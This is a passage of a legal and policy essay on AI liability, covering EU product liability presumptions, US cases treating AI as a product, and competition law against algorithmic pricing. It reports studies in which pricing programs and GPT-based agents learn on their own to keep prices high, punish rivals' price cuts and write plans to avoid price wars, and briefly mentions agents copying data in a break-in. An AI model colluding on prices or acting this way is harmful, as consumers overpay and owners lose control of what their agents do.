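The claimant must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 9 helps by letting her ask the court for the defendant's evidence once she has made her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. Article 10 then creates rebuttable presumptions, facts that the court accepts unless the defendant disproves them:

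| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
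| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a woman with diabetes normally injects about 8 units of insulin before lunch. Her app, which uses AI to estimate doses, recommends 40. She injects that amount, loses consciousness and wakes up in hospital. Her medical records prove the damage, and a doctor can testify that 40 units would make her collapse. But the app's maker suggests that she mistyped her meal, and without its logs she can't show that the software made the mistake.

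A screenshot of the recommendation, together with the doctor's opinion, should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. If the company withholds the logs, the court must presume that the app was defective, so she no longer has to find the error.

She still needs a causal link between the defect and the damage. The court can presume one if the damage is typical of "the defect in question," but if it has only presumed the defect, it hasn't identified what the defect is. A judge could describe it as a tendency to recommend unsafe doses, which typically results in an overdose. Otherwise she would have to prove the link herself, and the screenshot and the doctor's evidence largely do that. The presumption for excessively difficult cases fits less well, because it applies "despite the disclosure of evidence" and this company disclosed nothing.

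The company may try to rebut the presumption by showing that she entered 240 grams of carbohydrate instead of 24, but it would probably need the logs it withheld to do so. Even then, she could reply that a safe app would have flagged such an entry, since foreseeable use includes lapses of attention.

If the company had handed over everything, the logs might still have been too complex for her expert to explain. She could then rely on the last presumption in the table, which requires her to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The presumption should help most in countries whose courts demand near certainty. It may add little in Ireland, where claimants ordinarily have to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties," and Reed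 Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

A company with very damaging records may still prefer to withhold them, because losing one €50,000 claim costs much less than publishing evidence that would support a thousand others. The directive leaves further penalties for refusing disclosure to national law.

### Defenses and excluded losses

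A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, that the defect probably arose later and outside its control, or that the law required the defective feature. A component maker can also escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it.

The most important defense for AI is development risk, under which a company isn't liable if even the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This conflicts with the preamble's position on unexpected behavior. A developer might argue that nobody could have found the particular failure, and the claimant would answer that everyone knows such systems fail unexpectedly. A court's choice between those descriptions could decide the case, much as the words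 "of the kind" can decide foreseeability in English negligence law. The choice of country also matters. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries have chosen to keep the defense, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what a company owes the victim, but the victim's own fault may. A company can't exclude this liability by contract.

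The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It removes the old €500 threshold for property claims. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and they can't claim for property used only for work or data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves.

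The directive does not cover many of the harms AI agents cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent, and that the directive would make a company pay when its branded agent injures someone but not when the agent loses money. A rejected job applicant would get no compensation either. The Hugging Face break-in would fall outside the directive because the victim was a company and the agents copied data instead of destroying it.

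### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had done so: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

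The delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. An Austrian injured by a dosing app would have to rely on the existing statute or sue the state for implementing the directive late. Judges must interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording permits.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people and companies claim for losses that product liability excludes, including those from discrimination, wherever national law already allowed a claim.

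Its main presumption concerned causation. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. For example, a bank that ignored instructions to have staff review an AI system's loan refusals would have had to show that proper review would have made no difference. Courts could also have ordered a defendant to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach if the defendant refused.

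The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, and one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, is already a full rulebook. That reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a safety rulebook doesn't compensate anyone. But the withdrawn proposal would not have closed the gap for unintended harm either, because claimants would still have had to prove fault or get the court to presume it.

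### American courts and AI products

American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, not a product. The most prominent AI case to depart from that view is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product as far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

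That works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to the conversations, because a language model's design largely consists of what it is likely to say. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Other courts had already begun to examine software one feature at a time. Berbari and Laws describe a court that accepted a product claim against a ride-hailing app because the alleged harm came from how it verified drivers. In the federal litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media, the judge also considered individual features instead of ruling that software is always or never a product. The parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, brought product claims against OpenAI in August 2025. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes courts as beginning to accept AI systems as products, but *Garcia* was an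 early ruling by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025 but which has not become law. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*, the bill covers software that uses machine learning or other algorithmic models and can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. It would also make deployers liable if they substantially alter or misuse a system.

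*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses of AI need different liability rules. Some should fall under negligence, others under product liability or strict liability, and some under special legislation. Abraham and Sharkey expect that treating all AI as a product, all of it as a service, or all of it as immune from suit would usually fail. Tort law, however, has moved for centuries toward uniform standards, and they consider this a harder problem than the "black box," the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached a result. They think courts and scholars have made too much of the black box, because a judge can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a design was safe enough without knowing what happened inside the model.

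This seems right for cases that have little in common legally, such as a self-driving car and a chatbot that defames someone. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent that books flights, drafts contracts and suggests doses of medicine. Its developer would not know which rule applied until something went wrong, and an insurer would have to price the risk under every rule.

### When agents choose their own components

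Under product liability law, a driver injured by faulty brakes can usually sue both the carmaker and the company that supplied the brakes. American law holds the component maker liable if the component was itself defective, or if the company took a substantial part in fitting it into the larger product and the combination was dangerous. Garcia used a version of this rule against Google, which she accused of helping to build the model behind Character.AI, and the judge let that claim proceed too. Both grounds for liability assume that someone chose the parts before the sale and could test them together.

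An AI agent may choose its components while it is running. Suppose a health assistant finds a dosing service in a public directory and sends it the user's weight in pounds. The service expects kilograms, so it recommends 2.2 times the correct dose. Each product works properly with the software it usually connects to, and neither product's maker has heard of the other.

Under the American rule, the dosing company has a good defense because its service worked as designed and it took no part in the combination. The assistant's maker has a weaker defense because a reasonable alternative design would have confirmed the units before recommending a dose. The European directive leads to a similar result because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products.

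It is less clear whether the assistant's maker is liable for a defective service. The directive makes it liable if it made, authorized or consented to the connection, but making a connection technically possible isn't consent. The user would argue that a company that builds an agent to find and use other services has done more than make connections possible. That argument is persuasive, but the directive doesn't specify whether an agent's choice counts as its maker's choice.

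Companies also cannot test every chain of services that an assistant might use. If the directory lists 50 services and a task uses three different ones in sequence, there are 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 possible chains. The assistant may choose a different chain the next day, so an expert may be unable to reproduce the failure. The directive's disclosure rules cover the defendant's evidence but not third parties' evidence, which makes it hard for the user to identify a service farther down the chain. Some courts shift the burden of proof when one of several defendants must have caused the harm, but the claimant has to identify them first.

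A product liability claim is weakest when each product is as safe as the public can expect and the danger comes from how many are running. If one company had sold all nine agents in the experiment with identical instructions, a claimant could argue that the company should have foreseen how they would behave together. The claimant would have to show that at least one agent was defective on its own if nine companies had sold one each.

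## Market-wide remedies when prices rise without an agreement

A claimant who can't find a defect in any one of nine agents is in much the same position as a shopper who overpays because two stores' pricing programs have stopped competing. Each program maximizes profit, as its owner lawfully asked, and the stores have no agreement. Some competition authorities can order a market-wide remedy, which changes how a market works and doesn't require a finding that any firm broke the law.

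### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the founding experiment. They simulated two sellers with equal costs who set prices at the same moment, round after round. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of last round's two prices and its own next price. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation, and after each round the program updates one of them:

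new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, which is 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much future profit counts. The program first chooses prices at random, then gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate.

The researchers measured the result with a profit-gain index:

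profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index runs from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. Its average was between 0.7 and 0.9 in all the learning settings tested. In the baseline market, each seller would earn about 51% more profit in a perfect cartel than under competition, so an index of 0.85 means about 44% more profit.

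High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly designed program might have failed to find a more profitable price. The researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and observed how the other responded. Suppose both had settled on a price of 1.78, in a market where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Cutting to 1.58 earns the first program about 10% more in that round. In the next round its rival drops to about 1.54, the first program goes nearly as low, and each earns roughly 23% less than before the cut. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut was unprofitable overall.

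No one had written the punishment of price cuts into the programs. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, most of the extra profit disappeared, because a program with no record of a price cut can't punish it. Adding competitors lowered the index less than one might hope, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### Evidence from gas stations and language models

These programs learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, although prices began rising much earlier. A shop that changed its price every minute would take about 590 days, and one that changed it daily would take more than 2,300 years. Several economists, including den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel in 2022, doubt that firms would adopt such programs, since training is expensive and a competitor can exploit the result.

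The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they have bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing. A station's decision to buy software might depend on local conditions that also affect its margins, so they based their estimates on whether the brand's headquarters had adopted it. In a 2020 draft, they reported that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did.

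Better forecasting doesn't easily explain that pattern, because it should also help a station with no competitors. But the researchers couldn't see the software. If two neighboring stations bought from the same vendor, the vendor might have coordinated their prices, which is a different problem from programs that learn to collude on their own.

Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running on GPT-4 into nearly the same market for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize its user's long-run profit and never mentioned collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but both prompts tested led to prices above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated that profit was the goal, total profits came close to a monopoly's. Prices were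 markedly lower when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A company could pick either wording without realizing that the choice affects how hard it competes.

The agents also wrote plans for themselves. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the study reports that the main results hold for GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), a separate experiment, found that agents that could sell several products divided the market between them.

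*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most of this work still involves two sellers. Theory and laboratory experiments with people both suggest that collusion gets harder with more sellers. The algorithm's design matters too, since programs that also learn what they would have earned at other prices may end up competing. Miklós-Thal and Tucker argued in 2019 that better forecasts can make collusion less stable, because a seller that foresees high demand is more tempted to undercut. The experiments with programs show that they can learn to collude, and the German study suggests that some did, but nobody has a good estimate of how common this is.

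Prices can also rise without any punishment. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 40 − 10p + 6r units when it charges p dollars and its rival charges r. Competition would bring both prices to about $2.86, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $5. If each seller's program estimates demand from its own price alone, and the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each program will estimate demand as 40 − 4p. That estimate understates how sensitive customers are to price and makes $5 appear to be the best price. Either seller could earn 22.5% more by cutting its price to $3.50 while its rival stayed at $5, but its program's estimate doesn't show this.

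*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing systems can systematically push prices above the competitive level, even if the sellers' algorithms aren't exactly synchronized. Calvano and colleagues wouldn't call this collusion, because neither seller threatens the other, but the customer still pays the higher price of $5.

### Why the Sherman Act misses it

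Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read those words to require an agreement, so tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high merely by watching one another, is legal.

The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court couldn't write a sensible order against tacit collusion, because it would have to tell each firm to set prices as if its rivals wouldn't respond. His argument is weaker for software, because a court can order a company to remove a rival's price from a program's inputs, whereas it can't make a manager forget that price. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, whether or not anyone agreed to use them.

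Imputing intent to the companies, as Gervais and Nay suggest, wouldn't prove an agreement. If an agent wrote about the risk of a price war and a court attributed that concern to its owner, this would show only that the owner feared a price war, which is lawful. The FTC can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court rejected its case against makers of a gasoline additive who had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required evidence of either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason, and a company that tells its software to maximize profit has a legitimate reason.

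### When rivals share a vendor

Claimants have a better chance when competitors use the same pricing software. They can then allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. Two cases against the software company Cendyn show how important that agreement is to the claim.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Cendyn and several Las Vegas hotels that used its software to recommend room rates. The trial judge found no plausible agreement among the hotels, partly because the guests hadn't shown that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. On appeal, the guests dropped the hub-and-spoke theory and argued that each hotel's license from Cendyn restrained trade by itself. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in August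 2025 because the licenses neither required the hotels to follow the recommendations nor limited their freedom to compete. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

A similar suit over casino-hotels in Atlantic City survived in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), decided on July 29. Guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn private data on its prices and occupancy, and that Cendyn's software used all the hotels' data to recommend rates. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations, and staff needed special permission to override one.

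Parallel prices aren't enough to prove an agreement, so the court looked for "plus factors," additional facts that suggest one. The strongest was that occupancy at the casino-hotels fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%, according to the complaint. Casino-hotels make most of their money from gambling, which gives them an unusual reason to fill their rooms, so a hotel acting alone should have been tempted to cut its rates. The court also quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC: if it isn't acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every competitor's confidential plans and tell them all what to charge, it probably isn't acceptable for an algorithm either.

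Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision as the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The court decided only that the complaint is plausible, and the guests must still prove what the software did. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the decision could lead to Supreme Court review. The conflict with *Gibson* is narrower than it first appears, because the Ninth Circuit was not considering a hub-and-spoke claim. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among judges that a claim can go forward if competitors allegedly pooled confidential data and fails otherwise. Two hotels that each gave a language model the prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiment would not have pooled such data, so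 a claim against them would fail under that test.

### RealPage and California's AB 325

The government's largest case of this kind concerned RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The Department of Justice and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords fed it confidential lease data and received recommendations based on their competitors' data. Under the settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage must:

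- stop using competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates a rent;
- train its models only on nonpublic data at least 12 months old;
- not use models that estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents;
- stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the government. The terms look much like a market-wide remedy because they redesign a tool that many landlords share, but the government had to allege a violation to get them. They also let the tool keep using public rents. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment used only each other's public prices, so a complete ban on pooling private data would not have changed that experiment.

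California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, goes somewhat further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm," meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The definition is not limited to private data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also prohibits coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. A claimant no longer has to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes it easier to start a case.

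But the claimant must still prove an agreement or coercion in the end. AB 325 doesn't cover two sellers with separately built programs. If a court reads "method" broadly, two sellers whose agents run on the same language model might be using a common algorithm, but they would have neither agreed nor coerced anyone.

### Germany's Section 32f

In November 2023, Germany gave its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, the power to order changes in a market where no firm has broken a rule, under Section 32f of the competition act. The law professor Heike Schweitzer described this to parliament as a break with the existing system, in which every remedy depended on a proven infringement.

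The authority had to investigate the whole sector and publish a report, then establish a significant and continuing malfunction of competition. The statute's examples of a malfunction include uniform or coordinated conduct, which describes algorithmic pricing well and doesn't require an agreement. A malfunction counted as continuing if it had lasted or kept recurring for three years and nothing suggested that it would probably end within the next two. The authority could impose remedies only on firms that had contributed significantly to the malfunction, and only if ordinary competition law looked inadequate.

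The 2023 text, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2023), Germany's law gazette, allows orders that:

- give competitors access to data, interfaces or networks;
- regulate dealings between firms, or require open technical standards;
- prescribe certain kinds of contract;
- stop a firm from unilaterally disclosing information that encourages parallel conduct;
- separate the accounts or organization of business units.

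The ban on disclosure is the most useful of these remedies against pricing software, because a program can't retaliate against a rival's price cut that it can't detect.

Break-ups are possible but heavily restricted. The authority can order a firm to sell assets only if the firm is dominant or the authority has found it to be of paramount importance across markets, and only if milder measures wouldn't work as well. Two ordinary shops whose pricing programs have learned to collude would therefore never face a break-up. A firm can keep assets that it bought through a merger the authority cleared within the past ten years. It also doesn't have to sell an asset for less than half of its assessed value. If the price is below the assessed value, the state pays the firm half the difference, so a firm that sells a business assessed at €100 million for €70 million receives another €15 million.

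In March 2026, after war in Iran had raised fuel prices, parliament loosened the conditions within two weeks. According to *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026), the authority no longer has to show that a firm contributed to the malfunction or that ordinary competition law is inadequate, and it can impose remedies without first issuing a separate finding of a malfunction. Rengier and Preetz, who advised a major oil company on the legislation, don't list the three-year test among the changes.

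The contribution requirement was an obstacle to using the power against interaction harm. If twenty sellers' programs keep prices high together, each seller might argue that its contribution was insignificant. Dropping the requirement solves that problem, but it also allows orders against a seller that set its prices independently all along.

### A stalled first case

The Bundeskartellamt first used the power in the wholesale fuel market. Its report *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025) warned of risks from the price assessments that traders rely on. Argus Media and S&P Global supply the market with detailed, current price information, which could make it easier for sellers to coordinate. The inquiry found no collusion or manipulation, so the matter would have ended there under ordinary cartel law. On March 6, 2025, the authority nevertheless opened a proceeding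 to decide whether competition was malfunctioning (Bundeskartellamt, 2025).

SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a court in Düsseldorf let the two companies withhold information until it decides their appeals. The judges doubted that the authority could demand information at all in this kind of proceeding. They also thought that protecting the identities of the companies' sources under press law should outweigh enforcement. The authority appealed to the Federal Court of Justice and suspended the case.

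The court also questioned whether the authority could impose remedies on price information services that don't themselves trade in fuel, even under the stricter 2026 law. This doubt matters more for AI, because pricing software vendors such as Cendyn and RealPage don't rent out the hotel rooms or apartments their software prices. If the higher court agrees, the authority would have to regulate every user of a pricing tool, even though changing the tool would be far simpler.

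### Britain's market investigations and the EU's abandoned tool

British authorities have much more experience with this approach. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority asks whether any feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. A group of independent members decides, usually within 18 months, and can order remedies as drastic as selling off a business. The group doesn't have to find a malfunction that has lasted three years, and it can break up firms that aren't dominant. In 2009 the authority's predecessor told BAA, which owned seven British airports, to sell three of them, including Gatwick and Stansted, even though BAA hadn't broken competition law by owning them.

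A 2014 investigation of Britain's cement market is a closer parallel to algorithmic pricing. It concluded that the three largest producers were coordinating, without having to prove that they had agreed to. The remedies included the sale of a cement plant, a ban on general letters announcing price increases to customers, and limits on publishing recent sales data. Each producer could still set its own prices but would find it harder to see what the others were doing. A similar order could delay the data that pricing programs receive.

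In June 2020 the European Commission considered a comparable power, the New Competition Tool. It would have let the Commission impose remedies, but not fines, without finding an infringement. It was meant partly to address tacit collusion in concentrated markets where algorithms make prices more transparent. By December the Commission had dropped the general tool in favor of the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on large platforms that it designates individually. The EU therefore has no equivalent power for a market of, for example, five medium-sized sellers that use pricing algorithms.

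### Legal certainty, property and mistakes

Nettesheim (2023), a constitutional lawyer, objected that Section 32f gives firms no way to know when they are at risk, because its criteria describe market structures and neither economics nor competition theory supplies an agreed standard for when competition has malfunctioned. Franck (2023), who advised the ministry on the reform, replied that the power closes gaps left by cartel law and by rules for particular firms. Peitz (2023), an economist, similarly wrote in *Stellungnahme für den Wirtschaftsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* that the earlier law provided no remedy unless someone could prove abuse.

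Those are good reasons to have the power, but the standard is still missing. The uncertainty does less harm than it would in a criminal statute, because an order changes only future conduct and imposes no fine for past conduct.

A standard may be possible for pricing software. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an approach by Hartline and colleagues based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by pricing differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same. An auditor could estimate regret from sales records without knowing anyone's purpose. A seller in a competitive market has almost none, but both examples above would fail the test. The seller at $5 could have earned 22.5% more at $3.50, and the seller at 1.78 could have earned about 10% more at 1.58. An incompetent seller also has regret, so the test can't distinguish collusion from bad pricing.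 This weakness matters much less for an order that governs future pricing than for a fine.

The property objection has become stronger since March 2026. en2x (2026), the German fuel industry's association, warned that the amendment would weaken legal protection. Rengier and Preetz expect the Bundeskartellamt to have to read limits back into the law, because constitutional and EU principles of fault and proportionality still apply. They also note that EU law may let member states adopt stricter rules for a single firm's conduct but not for purely structural problems. A rule that delays everyone's price data should pass a proportionality review fairly easily, but an order to reorganize a company that did nothing to cause the problem might fail one.

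Regulators can also make things worse by publishing prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual buyers paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help customers bargain. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because the producers could see one another's discounts. German gas stations must report every price change in real time for publication online, which helps drivers but also gives each station's software the data to track competitors' prices.

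The March 2026 law also lets gas stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. Austria has had a similar rule for 15 years. Rengier and Preetz cite some studies that found benefits, others that found higher margins, and a recent one that found no significant effect on prices. One possible explanation for the poor results is that a station can't undo a price cut until the next noon, so trying a lower price is more expensive.

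The right remedy for high prices set by software depends on why the prices are high. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, programs with no memory of past prices set nearly competitive prices, which suggests that an authority should stop software from tracking rivals. But in the $5 example, prices were high because the programs ignored rivals. An authority that mistook the second situation for the first would order sellers to keep ignoring rivals, which is what raised prices. It would need to test a remedy on the sellers' actual software first, and the Düsseldorf ruling makes it doubtful that the Bundeskartellamt can demand the necessary information.

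### What customers don't get back

A successful market-wide remedy lowers future prices but doesn't compensate anyone for having overpaid. Suppose a million customers each overpay by €50 a year. Under the three-year test, they lose €150 million before the Bundeskartellamt can act, and more while it investigates and the firms appeal. The customers can't easily sue for that money, because a claim for damages under competition law requires an infringement and the authority hasn't found one.

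Claimants who can allege an agreement do much better. More than two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims about RealPage's software. German law also allows authorities to take profits from a firm that breaks competition rules. According to SZA, the Bundeskartellamt recently ordered Amazon to give up €59 million over its control of sellers' prices. Both payments depended on an alleged or proven violation, which is missing when separate programs learn to keep prices high.

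Legislators could add to these orders a compensation fund financed by the sellers in the market. That would revive the property objection, since some sellers would pay for overcharges they didn't cause. It would also require an estimate of the competitive price, which is harder to produce than an order to delay data.

These remedies require a market malfunction, which excludes most of the other harms that AI systems cause together. If five employers share a hiring tool that rejects the same 400 of 1,000 applicants, they may still compete vigorously for the other 600, so a competition authority would have no malfunction to correct.

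## Systemic-risk designation: duties imposed before harm occurs

Systemic-risk designation lets an authority impose extra duties before anyone has broken a rule or been hurt. A competition authority, by contrast, has to wait until a market is working badly. To designate a firm, service or model, the authority must find that its failure could cause widespread harm. That requires evidence about a failure that hasn't happened, and a company that doesn't want the duties has a strong incentive to challenge that evidence in court.

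### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

In 2008 the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers got into trouble and helped spread a financial crisis. None of them was supervised the way commercial banks are. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary.

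Section 113 of the act allows the council to put a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council must find that either serious financial distress at the company or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States." The second ground can apply even if the company is healthy. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary, so a designation needs seven votes when all ten seats are filled.

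The act lists ten factors for the council to consider, including how much the company borrows, how closely it is tied to other large firms, how much households and businesses rely on it for credit, and how strictly other agencies already regulate it. After a designation, the Federal Reserve sets requirements for the company's capital, cash reserves and risk management. The company must also plan how it could be wound up without causing a panic.

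Under this section, the council can designate only a financial company, meaning one with at least 85% of its revenue or assets tied to financial activities. An AI developer could supply every large bank in the country and still not qualify.

The council has designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. None is still designated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*, the council released three of them itself, ending with Prudential in October 2018, and MetLife won its release in court. GE Capital sold many of its financial businesses before its release. Defenders of designation could fairly count that as a success, since the company became less dangerous in order to escape the duties.

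### How MetLife got out

In July 2013 the council told MetLife that it was under consideration for designation. Over the next 14 months the council's staff met the company 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. The council designated MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one.

A court can overturn a designation only if it is "arbitrary and capricious," a standard that usually favors the government, but MetLife succeeded in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The guidance called for assessing a company's vulnerability to distress, but the council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. The guidance also defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy,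 and Collyer found that the council had abandoned that definition. She also held that refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife was unreasonable in itself. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018.

The council could have avoided the first problem by explaining why it had changed its approach. Cost and likelihood are harder to resolve, because considering them can shift the question from what a failure *could* do to what it probably will do. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, the chance of failure is 1 in 500 each year, and supervision would halve that chance. The expected benefit of supervision is $400 million a year (400 billion × 0.001). If supervision costs $600 million a year, the firm avoids designation. But if the chance of failure is really 1 in 200, the benefit is $1 billion and the council should designate the firm.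 Nobody can tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 200 by studying a company that has never failed, and an estimate of a new AI model's chance of failure would be little better than a guess.

### The 2026 proposal

The council's guidance has changed with the presidency. In 2019 it raised the bar for designation, in 2023 it lowered the bar, and on March 25, 2026, it proposed to raise it again. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), the council would:

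- look first at risky activities across the financial system, and consider naming a company only if regulators can't or don't deal with the risk that way;
- designate a company only if the expected benefits justify the expected costs, including costs to economic growth;
- assess how likely the company is to get into serious distress;
- require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, where the 2023 framework required only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support it;
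- identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to avoid designation.

The council says it would use the estimate only in judging the benefits and wouldn't have to find that distress is reasonably likely. That leaves it some room to account for rare disasters, but a company's lawyers could probably still dispute the estimate.

The proposal is apparently not yet final. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026), the council discussed the public comments on July 15 and said it would keep working toward a final version. It also heard from its AI working group at that meeting. For the September 29 meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes only on the budget and earlier minutes.

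Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, objects that the change would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. The objection is plainly correct, and making designation harder is the purpose of the change. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quotes council member Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, as saying the council should first address risks "at their source". Gould had worked on MetLife's lawsuit as a private attorney.

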